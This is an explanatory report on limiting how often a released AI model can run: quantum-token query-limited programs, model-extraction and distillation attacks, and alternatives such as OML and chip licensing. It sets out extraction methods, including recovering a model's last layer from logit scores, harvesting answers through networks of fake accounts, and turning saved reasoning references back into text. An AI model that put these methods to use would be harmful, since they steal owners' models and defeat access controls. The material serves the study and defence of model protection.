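In September 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed query-limited programs to solve both problems. The owner delivers one token, and Bob makes the others as he goes along. Each run uses up a token and passes the program's memory to the next run in a form that Bob can't read or change. The work is purely theoretical, and its security proof assumes a perfect black box.

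### Tokens that Bob makes himself

With the earlier signing tokens, Bob can't sign two messages with one token, but the owner can, because the owner knows the secret set of strings behind it. In 2020, Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry introduced a stronger kind of token, called a one-shot signature. Anyone can make one using a shared public string. Each token comes with a serial number, and not even its maker can sign two messages under the same serial number.

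Liu and colleagues use these signatures to build one-shot programs, which are obfuscated programs that accept an input only if Bob has signed it with a token. Each program therefore runs on one input per serial number.

On its own, a limit of one run per token would let Bob make a thousand tokens and run the program a thousand times. The program can prevent this because the token's serial number is also an input, and Bob can't choose it freely. The program can be written to reject every serial number that an earlier run hasn't approved, which makes Bob's spare tokens useless.

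### Three runs of a three-run program

Suppose k is 3 and the program is a language model. The owner gives Bob four things:

- an obfuscated program that contains the model, an encryption key and a signing key
- the program's starting memory, which holds an empty conversation and a count of 0, all encrypted
- a first token, with serial number s1
- a certificate, which is a signature tying the encrypted memory to s1.

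For his first run, Bob does the following:

1. He makes a new token and notes its serial number, s2.
2. He puts his prompt, the encrypted memory, the certificate and s2 into one message, and signs the message with the first token. This uses up the token.
3. He gives the message and the signature to the obfuscated program, which checks his signature and the certificate.
4. The program decrypts the memory, sees that the count is below 3, and runs the model.
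5. It adds the new exchange to the conversation, raises the count to 1, and encrypts the memory again.
6. It gives Bob the answer, the new encrypted memory, and a new certificate tying that memory to s2.

The next two runs work the same way:

| Run | Serial number used up | Count before | Count after | New certificate is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | 0 | 1 | s2 |
| 2 | s2 | 1 | 2 | s3 |
| 3 | s3 | 2 | 3 | s4 |

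Bob can still try a fourth run. He has a working token with serial number s4 and a valid certificate for it, so both signatures pass. But the program decrypts the memory, finds a count of 3 and rejects the attempt.

### Why a fork fails

Suppose Bob copies all his files after the first run. He then asks a follow-up question, dislikes the answer, restores the files and tries a different question. The restored memory and certificate are genuine, as in the rollback attack on an enclave, but the certificate works only with s2, and he has used up that token. He has three ways to try to get around this:

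- **Sign a second message under s2.** One-shot signatures rule this out. Making another token with the same serial number doesn't help either, because he can't produce two usable ones.
- **Get a certificate that ties the old memory to a fresh serial number.** Only the first run could issue one. Bob included s2 in the message he signed for that run, so asking for a different number would mean signing a second message under s1.
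- **Forge a certificate.** He would have to break the signature scheme that the program uses.

The certificates also contain a random string and a hash of it. The proof uses them to trace every certified memory back to the run that produced it, so that the runs form an unbroken chain from s1.

### One history of runs

If Bob has a quantum computer, he can run the program, avoid reading the answer, and undo everything, as he can with single-use tokens. The limit therefore can't just be on how often he starts the program. Liu and colleagues instead extend the idea of a single effective query to one "effective execution path". Bob can know the results of only one ordered history of runs, in which each run starts from the memory that the previous one left.

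The definition uses an idealised interface that treats the history of runs as a stack. Bob can add a run to the top or undo the top one, but he can't alter a run further down. To change his second prompt after three runs, he has to undo the third run and then the second. If he has read a long, random answer in the third run, he can't undo it, so he can't undo the two runs below it either.

Chaining several copies of the earlier single-query interface would not have worked, partly because it could leave gaps in the history. If Bob could undo the second run while keeping the third, the history would contain the third run without the one before it. The stack prevents this by letting Bob undo only the most recent remaining run.

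The other problem comes from predictable programs. For example, a program might ignore its input and output 1 on the first run, 2 on the second and 3 on the third. The earlier interface doesn't record a query whose answer was certain, so it would stay on the first memory and output 1 every time. No simulator using that interface could therefore imitate the real program. The new interface records each run until Bob undoes it, even if the answer was certain.

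This makes the definition achievable, but it doesn't make predictable programs safe. If an answer is certain, Bob can still read it and then undo the run, which also lowers the count. With a classifier that always gives the same image the same label, he can classify thousands of images even if k = 3. As with a single-use token, the limit works only if the answers are random enough.

### Long programs and large k

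The size and preparation time of the owner's token grow only polylogarithmically in k, or no faster than some power of log k. The length of a binary counter, for example, grows logarithmically, from 7 bits to count to 100 to 20 bits to count to a million. Supplying a million single-use tokens instead would take about 66 billion qubits, at the earlier estimate of 65,536 qubits per token.

The total number of tokens doesn't fall, though, because Bob has to make a new one for every run, so he needs a quantum computer that can prepare one-shot tokens, not just a way to store and measure qubits.

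The same method helps with programs that run for a long time. A query-limited program can carry out a long computation in small steps, each of which uses one quantum token and saves its progress in the encrypted memory, so the owner no longer has to turn the longest possible run into one big circuit. The package then grows with the length of the code rather than the running time. For a language model, each step could produce one text token, so a 500-token answer would use 500 quantum tokens but still count as one run.

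### Budgets and bills

The encrypted memory can hold a running total of costs instead of a count of runs. Suppose Bob buys a budget of 1,000 units, and the program charges more for longer prompts and answers. If his first two queries cost 300 and 500, the program will refuse a third that costs 250. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could then tell him to contact the seller to buy more. This suits a language model better than a fixed number of runs, since one run might take a thousand times as much computation as another.

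In a pay-per-use program, the owner doesn't set a limit in advance. Bob runs the program as often as he likes and later proves how much he has used:

1. He runs the program in a special proof mode.
2. It outputs the total cost with a signature on it, and changes its memory to "halted".
3. He sends the signed total to the owner, who checks the signature.

The program halts so that Bob can't get a low bill and then keep using the program. Liu and colleagues prove that he can't get the owner to accept a total other than the cost of the runs in his history.

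Runs that the user has undone don't count. That is fair if the user learned nothing from them, but the user could also read a predictable answer, undo the run and pay nothing. The program also can't make the user come back and pay, so its owner would probably want a deposit or a budget as well.

### Passing on the unused runs

Bob can give the rest of his runs to someone else, say Carol, by exchanging ordinary messages with her:

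1. Carol makes a token and sends Bob its serial number.
2. Bob runs the program in transfer mode, using his current token. This leaves the memory unchanged but ties it to Carol's serial number.
3. Bob sends Carol the obfuscated program, the encrypted memory and the new certificate.

If Bob started with 100 runs and has used 40, Carol now has 60. Bob can keep copies of all the files, but he has used up his token, and the certificate works only with Carol's. Carol can pass the program on in the same way.

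The owner can use a similar exchange for the original delivery. Bob makes the first token and sends its serial number, so the owner needs neither a quantum computer nor a quantum connection.

Carol receives the program's memory along with the runs. For a language model, this memory includes Bob's conversation. The conversation is encrypted, but she could ask the model what he said. An owner who allows transfers might want transfer mode to clear the conversation and keep only the run count.

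### What stands in the way

Liu and colleagues prove security only in the classical oracle model. They suggest that indistinguishability obfuscation could replace the model's black box in practice, but they have no proof that the result would be secure.

A general proof of the same kind of security for real code is impossible, because a one-time program is a special case of a query-limited program and the known counterexamples for one-time programs apply here too. For programs with memory, Liu and colleagues leave open how to define a weaker form of security that real code could achieve, and how to construct programs that meet it. Even with a suitable definition, the owner would have to obfuscate a program that contains the whole model.

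Bob also has to keep the chain's current token intact between runs. If it decays, he loses every run he has left, because the certificate works only with that token's serial number. With 100 separate tokens, he would lose only one run for each token that decayed. If each token has a 1% chance of failing before he uses it, he would get about 63 runs on average from a chain of 100, compared with 99 from separate tokens.

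### Refreshing the program before it decays

Stambler (2025), in *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement*, had already described a similar chain, in which each one-time program outputs the next. The chain lets Bob keep a program for weeks even if his qubits last only a minute. Until he is ready to enter a real input, he keeps entering a blank one, and each time the program returns only a fresh version of itself on new qubits. When he enters a real input, the program gives him the answer and replaces itself with one that does nothing. Stambler uses this for a single run, but adding a counter should extend it to k runs.

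The new qubits don't have to be entangled with the old ones, so an error in one round doesn't spread through the qubits to the next. To handle errors within a round, Bob signs each input bit with many tokens, and the program accepts the bit if more than half the signatures are valid. He can't sign both 0 and 1, because he would need more than half the tokens for each.

Suppose each token works 90% of the time, the input has 256 bits, and Bob refreshes the program twice a minute for a week, or about 20,000 rounds. By a standard bound, 63 tokens per bit are enough to keep the chance of any failure below 1%. For a year of refreshes, 76 per bit are enough. The only assumption Stambler needs about the noise is that errors in separate pieces of hardware are independent. The tokens could be on several small quantum computers that exchange only ordinary messages.

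In return, Stambler makes the stronger assumption that the black box measures every query before answering. Bob then can't query it in superposition, so he can't rewind it, and the run limit holds even for programs whose answers are completely predictable.

Obfuscated code on Bob's own quantum computer wouldn't behave like this. Stambler suggests using a trusted execution environment (an enclave), custom hardware or a trusted third party instead. With an enclave, the tokens would solve the rollback problem without a protected counter, because restoring an old file doesn't restore a used token. But the tokens don't protect the model's weights if Bob breaks into the chip.

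According to Liu and colleagues, Stambler's scheme also requires the owner to communicate with each new recipient, whereas their own scheme lets any holder pass the program on.

*Beyond NISQ Assumptions* (2026) constructs a one-time memory from a much simpler black box, a random function that Bob can query only with ordinary inputs. Earlier proposals need a box designed to check their tokens. In practice, a hash function would replace the random function. But anyone can compute a hash function, and with a good enough quantum computer Bob could do so in superposition, which the proof doesn't cover.

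### Broadcasting a program to many users

Barhoush and Salvail (2023), in *Powerful Primitives in the Bounded Quantum Storage Model*, assume instead that attackers can store only a fixed number of qubits at certain moments, though their computing power and ordinary memory may be unlimited. The owner can create such a moment by pausing the transmission, since storing even a small quantum state for a few seconds is very difficult today.

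Under this assumption, Barhoush and Salvail construct one-time programs that need no computational assumptions and no black box. Bob measures each qubit as it arrives, so he needs no quantum memory. The equipment only has to prepare, send and measure single qubits, and they suggest using satellites built to distribute encryption keys.

If the owner sends such a program to many people, an attacker can pretend to be a thousand of them and collect a thousand runs. Their k-time program broadcast is designed to stop this:

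1. The owner sends each user a one-time program whose answer is masked with a random string. Each copy has a different mask.
2. The owner also sends a few qubits that contain the mask in scrambled form.
3. The user runs the program and writes down the masked answer, but has to keep the qubits.
4. Once everyone has a copy, the owner announces how to unscramble the qubits. Users can then recover their masks and read their answers.

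The attacker can collect a thousand masked answers but can unmask only those whose qubits he has stored. If each mask takes 100 qubits and he can store 1,000, he gets roughly ten answers. The scheme is secure against attackers who can store about e^√m qubits, where m is the number an honest user needs. Ignoring constants, if an honest user needs 100 qubits, an attacker would need more than about 22,000 to break it.

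This k differs from the k in a query-limited program because an honest user is guaranteed only one run, and k is the most that an attacker can get, much like n for the protein vials. The owner has to estimate k from the attacker's equipment. Unlike the estimate for the vials, this one only has to be right during the broadcast, because an attacker who buys a better quantum memory the following year can't recover qubits that are already gone.

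Users also have to choose their inputs when the program arrives, so they can't save the program for later. The number of qubits grows with the size of the program because the owner delivers the keys for each instruction by quantum transfer. Generating one text token with a 7-billion-weight model takes about a trillion AND gates, so the owner would probably have to send trillions of qubits to every user.

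## What a user can learn from k permitted runs

If one of these methods works perfectly, Bob gets exactly k answers from the owner's model. The model stays secret except for those k pairs of inputs and outputs and whatever Bob can work out from them. He can recover a simple scoring formula in full from a few dozen runs. For a large language model, he would need millions of answers to recover the exact weights, but far fewer to train a useful imitation.

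Almashaqbeh and colleagues suggested that a run limit might prevent reverse engineering, over-use and mission creep. A well-chosen k can make reverse engineering much harder if users don't pool their runs. It prevents over-use only if the owner is careful about what counts as a run, and it does almost nothing to prevent mission creep.

### Simple models

Suppose the program is a lender's secret formula, which multiplies income by one weight and debts by another, then adds a constant. Bob runs it with both inputs at 0 and gets the constant. He then runs it with income at 1 and debts at 0, and subtracts the constant from the result to get the first weight. A third run gives him the second weight in the same way, and he can now score anyone without the program.

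In general, a user needs d + 1 exact outputs to recover a formula with d weights and a constant. With k = 3, a program for the lender's formula can therefore meet the secrecy condition and still let the user recover the whole formula.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions, which put a weighted sum like the lender's through a fixed S-shaped curve to get a probability. Anyone can reverse the curve, so d + 1 probabilities are again enough. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested. At Google's prices, the attack would have cost less than ten cents. Any customer who wanted more than d + 1 predictions could therefore save money by extracting the model first.

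They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 weights and constants. No formula gives its weights directly, so they searched for weights that fitted the answers:

| Queries | Agreement on realistic inputs | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.2% | 94.3% |
| 2,225 | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| 4,450 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Half a query per weight was enough for a good copy, partly because each answer contained five probabilities. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of such attacks, gives a figure of one to four queries per weight when the attacker knows the model's architecture.

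The owner can make extraction harder by returning only the most likely category, without the probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times more queries. Withholding the probabilities may therefore protect a k-time program more than halving k.

Extraction can also expose the training data. In one test, the researchers used 41,216 queries to copy a face-recognition model with 412,160 weights. They then used the copy to reconstruct pictures of all 40 people in the training data. An earlier method that queried the model directly would have needed about 800,000 queries to do the same.

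### The exact weights of a language model

Counting gives a minimum number of runs that Bob needs to learn all of a large model's weights. Suppose the model has 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 1.1 × 10^11 bits. A 500-token answer, at 16 bits per token, contains at most 8,000 bits, so k runs can produce at most 2^(8,000k) different series of answers, even if Bob chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers. If there are more possible sets of weights than series of answers, at least two sets must produce the same series, and Bob can't tell which of them is in the program.

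A 14-gigabyte model has about 1.1 × 10^11 bits of weights, and each answer gives the user at most 8,000 bits. The user therefore needs at least 14 million runs, approximately, to be able to identify any possible set of weights. At one answer every ten seconds, this would take more than four years. With k = 100, the user gets at most 100 kilobytes of information about the model.

A user would probably need many more than 14 million runs, since real text is predictable and carries much less than 16 bits per token. The bound also doesn't give a way to work out the weights from the answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains that the methods for copying whole networks exactly only work on small networks of a simpler kind.

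But the bound assumes that Bob starts with no knowledge of the weights. Suppose the owner took a public model and trained 10 million additional weights. The secret part is then only 160 million bits, and the minimum falls to 20,000 runs. Many different sets of weights also behave identically (for example, swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the output), so Bob doesn't need to know which set the owner used.

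The format of the answer matters even more. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and then picks one token. If the program also printed those scores, with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and 16 bits per score, each answer would contain about 500 million bits, and the minimum would fall from 14 million runs to about 214.

That figure is too low because the scores are not independent. The network's last layer computes all of them from a much shorter list of numbers, which has 4,096 entries in one common 7-billion-weight model. This raises the minimum to about 3,400 runs, still a tiny fraction of 14 million.

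Carlini and colleagues used the same fact to recover the last layer of commercial language models. If the list has 4,096 entries, then after 4,096 independent sets of scores, every further set is a combination of the earlier ones. This reveals the size of the list. The scores also reveal the layer's weights, apart from a change of coordinates that the outputs can't determine. If a k-time program printed every score, nine 500-token answers would probably be enough.

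The commercial services showed only a few scores at a time, so the researchers needed many more queries:

| OpenAI model | Queries for the size of the list | Cost | Queries for the whole layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Under 2 million | $1 | Under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | Under 4 million | $2 | Under 40 million | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Under 40 million | $200 | Under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |

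OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were correct. In a 7-billion-weight model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the last layer has only about 2% of the weights, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract weights from earlier layers.

The attack also relied on a setting that let users raise or lower the score of a chosen token. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them, but the owner of a k-time program can't change copies that customers already have. The safest choice is for the program to accept and return only text from the start.

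### Copying the behaviour

Bob may just want a model that does the same job about as well, rather than the weights themselves. He can usually start from a public model that already writes fluent text, so he only needs the permitted answers to train it on what the owner's model does better. Training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

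Copying a specialised model from its outputs can be cheap. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Collecting the outputs cost about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's. The Cohere model was easier to copy, probably because the researchers' own model started from a public model similar to Cohere's.

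For large language models, the best recent evidence comes from AI companies that found others copying their models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of harvesting answers from its Claude models through fake accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) described larger campaigns, some of them by the same companies:

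| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
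| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has reported this. According to Just Security, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

These are claims by companies about their competitors, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The figures don't show how good the resulting copies were. They also include exchanges that served other purposes. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

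More importantly for the choice of k, the table shows only how much these companies took, which may be far more than they needed. Anthropic reported in September that it had found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it didn't give a number. Even the smallest campaign would have used up 1,500 programs with k = 100, but a few hundred good examples might be enough to copy a narrow skill, such as a particular style of writing.

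The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the most valuable data for someone trying to copy the model is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A k-time program could hide this reasoning and return only the final answer.

Anthropic had tried something similar by having Claude return a reference to its reasoning instead of the full text. The service could use this reference to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session. A k-time program that stores a conversation in encrypted memory could have the same weakness, so the owner should delete the reasoning before the program saves the conversation.

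A run limit does make it harder to look for such weaknesses. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the methods that worked on a larger scale. With k = 100, Bob would have to choose his experiments carefully.

### What counts as a run

Over-use is the aim that a run limit seems to meet by definition, but the same k can allow very different amounts of use. For k = 100, an answer of up to 500 tokens and a conversation of up to 20 answers, the maximum is:

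| One run is | Answers | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Part of one | 100 |
| One answer | 100 | 50,000 |
| One conversation | 2,000 | 1 million |

If a run is one answer, Bob can still put many questions into each prompt. For example, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has room for about 40 short customer reviews, so in 100 runs he can learn which of about 4,000 reviews are positive. Limiting the length of the prompt reduces that number but also stops honest users from asking about long documents.

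How much a user can learn from k runs depends on what counts as a run. In their attacks on simple models, Tramèr and colleagues could choose all their inputs in advance, and the services they studied accepted many inputs in one batch. If a batch counted as one run, a single run would reveal the entire model.

Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries and tokens their attack needed. They could collect more scores per query by making the model write longer answers. Making answers 100 times longer cuts the number of queries by a factor of 100, but it only cuts the number of tokens roughly in half. A limit on tokens is therefore harder for someone extracting the model to get around than a limit on answers. The query-limited programs of Liu and colleagues could enforce a token limit.

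### Pooled runs and stored answers

The limit applies to each copy of the program, so ten customers who work together have 10 × k runs. If recovering a formula takes 41 outputs, five customers with ten runs each have enough. They can agree on which inputs to use and combine their outputs.

The campaigns against Claude worked in much the same way. The three companies that Anthropic named in February made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, roughly 670 each. Xiaomi's later campaign averaged about 270 exchanges per account. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would have had little effect on either average. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

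The owner of a k-time program has an advantage here, because nobody can create another copy by opening an account. If the owner releases only 50 copies, users together have at most 50 × k runs. Selling copies to anyone gives up most of this advantage. A transfer feature like the one Liu and colleagues designed would make pooling even easier, since users could sell their leftover runs to a single buyer.

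Bob can also save the answers and reuse them as often as he likes, because the limit only restricts how many new answers he can get. If he runs a help desk, he could ask the model the 100 most common questions and show the saved answers to a million visitors.

A customer who stays within the limit can still contribute to a copy of the model, because other people may collect his answers without his knowledge. According to the September report, resellers often saved their customers' conversations with US models and sold them to AI companies. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as its own model's, and kept at least some of them for training.

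### Limiting what the model does

A program with k = 100 gives Bob 100 runs, whether he uses them for the agreed job or something else. For example, hospital staff who receive a model to summarise medical records could use the runs to screen job applicants.

To prevent this, the owner can build in a rule like the date check in Alice's signing program. The program then runs the model only if the input passes, and Bob can't remove the check.

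The most reliable rules are those a program can check exactly. For example, a hospital's scanner could digitally sign every image, and the program could reject any unsigned image. Bob could then use the model only on real scans, as long as he couldn't obtain the scanner's signing key. In a garbled program, checking the signature would add to the file's size for each permitted run.

Free text is harder, because the program has to judge what the user is asking for. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* describes a 2025 test of filters that look for dangerous requests. The filters reduced successful jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) by more than 80%. They also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and required 23.7% more computation. If a garbled model grew by the same proportion, the file for one token in the earlier example would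 increase from 34 to 42 terabytes.

A refused input should still use up a run. Otherwise Bob could reword his request as many times as he liked until a version passed. Anthropic now similarly charges persistent abusers for queries it blocks, according to The Tribune.

Even a good filter can miss the purpose of a request. Anthropic describes a group of dating apps that used Claude to play fake users, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange showed that the dating apps were deceiving their customers.

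Distillation is also hard to recognise from a single prompt. One prompt like those copiers used asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, a request many honest customers also make. Anthropic recognised the campaign because variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. A program with memory could compare the prompts it receives and refuse the fiftieth variation. But it can't compare them with prompts sent to other customers' copies, and the program's owner, unlike the operator of a hosted service, doesn't see any of the prompts.

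Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data that copiers collected by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and made it harder to use networks of accounts to probe Claude's reasoning. An owner could build a similar filter into a k-time program, but could not ban an account after noticing suspicious use.

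Restricting Bob to harmless topics may not prevent copying either, because he could still collect useful training data. Anthropic found that a model distilled from Claude could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects, because the copy had learned to reason better in general.

### Choosing k

The owner has to choose a k that is large enough for an honest customer and too small for a copier. This takes four numbers:

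- W is the number of runs an honest customer needs.
- T is the number of examples that would be enough to make a useful copy.
- e is the largest number of examples Bob can get from one run.
- M is the number of copies of the program that one group could collect.

The owner then needs k to be at least W, and k · e · M to be less than T.

Suppose a hospital wants to draft 20 letters a day on 250 working days a year. That takes 5,000 runs, and a 10% allowance for mistakes brings W to 5,500. For T, the owner might start with 150,000, the size of the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February report. That campaign may have collected far more than it needed, so the owner divides by ten, which is a guess, and uses T = 15,000. If Bob can fit two short letters into one answer, e is 2.

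The upper limit on k then depends on how many copies one group could collect:

| Copies collected | k must be below | Working days at 20 letters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | 375 |
| 2 | 3,750 | About 187 |
| 10 | 750 | About 37 |
| 100 | 75 | Less than 4 |

If the hospital is the only customer, k = 5,500 gives it enough runs for a year and stays below the threshold. If two hospitals might pool their answers, no single k meets both conditions. The owner could sell smaller packages and renew them, but Bob keeps his old answers, so each renewal counts as another copy. Even a single hospital would exceed the threshold if it received a second package of 5,500 runs.

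If the limit is enforced with protein vials that an attacker can read n times, the owner also has to divide the upper limit by n. If n is 5, a single hospital's k has to stay below 1,500, enough for only 75 working days.

The limit depends on T, the number the owner knows least about. If 1,500 examples were enough for a useful copy, the limit for one hospital would fall from 7,500 runs to 750. For a formula with 40 weights and a constant, the owner knows that T is exactly 41, and a hospital that runs the formula 20 times a day would have enough outputs to copy it on the third day.

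## Use-limited release compared with other ways of giving access

An owner can host a model as a service or release its weights for anyone to download. Researchers have also proposed models that need the owner's approval for every use, and chips that stop working without a current licence. A k-time program needs no contact with the owner after delivery, so the user's inputs stay private and the owner doesn't have to pay for a server. But without that contact, the owner can't see misuse, withdraw access or correct a fault.

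### What a hosted service can enforce

Every prompt to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, which gives the provider many ways to intervene. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the controls available at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock. All seven of the enforcement mechanisms in this September 2026 survey were already in commercial use. A k-time program could reproduce only some of them:

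| Mechanism in use at hosted services | In a k-time program |
|---|---|
| Access only for approved accounts | The owner can choose customers only at delivery |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Possible, but the filter stays as delivered |
| Limits on where the model runs | Only if the hardware can prove its location |
| Rate limits | k limits the total; limiting the rate would need a clock |
| Rules on what an AI agent may do | The program can check what the model proposes, but Bob's computer carries it out |
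| Isolated environments for the agent's tools | Bob controls the environment |
| Slowing, suspending or ending access | Not possible |

Ansari's rating means only that a major provider sells a working version of the mechanism, which may still be incomplete or easy to evade. The full survey, which also covers monitoring and verification, includes 20 mechanisms. Ansari considers 13 adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state.

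Rate limits look the most like a k-time program, but they restrict how many requests a customer can make in a given period, not the total number. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute when Ansari checked in May 2026. At that rate, a customer could make 10,000 requests in 200 minutes and 72,000 in a day, and then continue the next day.

Providers also keep records. By default, OpenAI stores its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Google's standard period is 90 days. Some OpenAI customers can arrange for the company to keep nothing, but they have to trust that it does. None of the four services lets customers verify through its normal interface that a particular model is running inside an enclave, although the hardware for this exists.

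With open weights, Bob can run the model offline and in private for as long as he likes, and the owner can't recall it. He can also remove the safeguards built into the model by retraining it. Ansari notes that a model running on someone's own computer leaves no shared record for anyone to monitor.

### Approving every run

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, tried to combine local use with the owner's control. OML stands for "Open-access, Monetizable, and Loyal". Bob downloads the whole model, but it works properly only on inputs that the owner has approved:

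1. Bob computes a hash of his prompt and sends it to the owner.
2. If the owner approves, the owner signs the hash and sends back the signature, called a permission token.
3. Bob enters the prompt and the token into the model on his own computer.
4. The model checks that the token matches the prompt. Without a valid token, it gives a poor answer or none.

Restoring a snapshot doesn't help Bob, because he still has no token for a new prompt. OML therefore avoids the reset attack without special memory, but it involves the owner in every run, much like MLCapsule's version with signed hashes. Bob could collect tokens for a list of prompts and then go offline, but he couldn't ask a follow-up question that wasn't on the list.

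The definition doesn't prevent Bob from reusing a token with the same prompt. If the model samples its words at random, he could get a thousand different answers from one token, whereas a k-time program would count each answer toward its limit.

The check in step 4 is hard to protect. If it is an ordinary instruction in the program, Bob can find it and delete it. Cheng and colleagues want to weave the check into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it ruins the model. They prove that indistinguishability obfuscation would make this possible, so the ideal version of OML faces the same obstacle as many k-time programs. They also consider three other methods:

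- **Ordinary software obfuscation** hardly slows the model, but it has no security proof, and a determined attacker may be able to undo it.
- **An enclave** can protect the check if the hardware is secure. Cheng and colleagues ruled this out for large models because they thought that suitable GPUs weren't available, which is no longer true.
- **Homomorphic encryption** lets Bob run an encrypted model whose answers only the owner can decrypt. It often makes the computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower.

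Even with a perfect check, the owner would still have to limit use by capping the number of tokens. Cheng and colleagues prove that a user with enough approved answers can train an accurate copy.

The version they built, OML 1.0, tries to catch unapproved use afterwards instead of blocking it. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret prompts, known as fingerprints. Companies that want to host the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and report every use. Inspectors send the secret prompts to these companies' public services. If a service gives the secret response and the company hasn't reported that use, the company loses its deposit.

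A company that hides 5% of its queries has a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of escaping 100 inspections. But hosts often retrain a model for their own purposes, and in the researchers' tests this erased up to about half the fingerprints. Losing half would raise the company's chance of escaping to about 8%. Inspections also don't cover people who run the model at home.

OML also has a conflict between privacy and safety. Cheng and colleagues want the owner to enforce safety rules before the model runs, but an owner who receives only a hash of the prompt can't tell whether the prompt is dangerous. The owner can still refuse a particular customer or stop after a certain number of runs, but has to see the prompt or rely on a filter inside the model to judge whether it is safe.

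*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) proposes giving the power of approval to the community that built the model. Bob would still need permission, but from that community.

### Licensing the chip

Chip licensing comes from a different debate, about how governments could control the computing power needed to train powerful AI models. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and co-authors at the research organisation RAND proposed chips that work fully only with a current licence. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the system needs a licence, a usage meter, and a way to slow or stop the chip.

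Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, described a simple version that could reach existing chips through an update to their built-in software:

1. A regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a chip.
2. The chip checks the signature and its identity number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
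3. The chip records the licence number and starts work, subtracting each clock cycle from the allowance.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it gets another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles per second would use them up in just under six days. The chip can stay offline, because its owner can request licences for it from another computer. The regulator can withdraw permission by not issuing the next licence.

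This design has the same rollback problem as an enclave. If Bob can restore an old record of used licences, he can use a licence again. Petrie suggests recording them in tiny fuses on the chip that can't be reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each six-day licence used up one of 100 fuses, the fuses would last about 20 months. Longer licences would make the fuses last longer, but the regulator would have to wait longer for an unwanted licence to run out.

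Later proposals mostly try to make the lock harder to break. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would check for permission separately and control an essential part of the chip. Even 10,000 blocks would add at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a proposed "Compute Pause Button", which would let governments stop training runs above an agreed size.

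Petrie thought a software-based version might be ready within a year. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still classed on-chip metering, off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D". This earlier survey cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for the chips to become widespread. The basic idea has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences that unlock extra features on their processors.

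### Crypto-fed computation

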